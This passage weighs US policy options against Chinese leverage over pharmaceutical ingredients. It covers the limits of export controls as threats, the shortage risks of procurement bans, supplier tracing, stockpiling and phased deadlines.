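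An export control might still be useful as a threat. If China withheld medicines, the United States could threaten to cut off equipment that Chinese drug factories need, but the threat might not be very credible because carrying it out would make the shortage worse. Neither an export control nor a procurement ban does much about basic ingredients if the companies that buy them don't know who made them. The government would first have to require drug companies to trace their suppliers.

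A procurement ban could cause the kind of shortage it is meant to prevent. China could respond by withholding drug ingredients, as it did with rare earths, and would have the most bargaining power in the years before replacement factories opened. The government can lower that risk by stockpiling and by delaying the ban on each product until a second supplier is ready. This would cost more at first, and companies might put off switching suppliers if they expected the government to keep extending the deadline.
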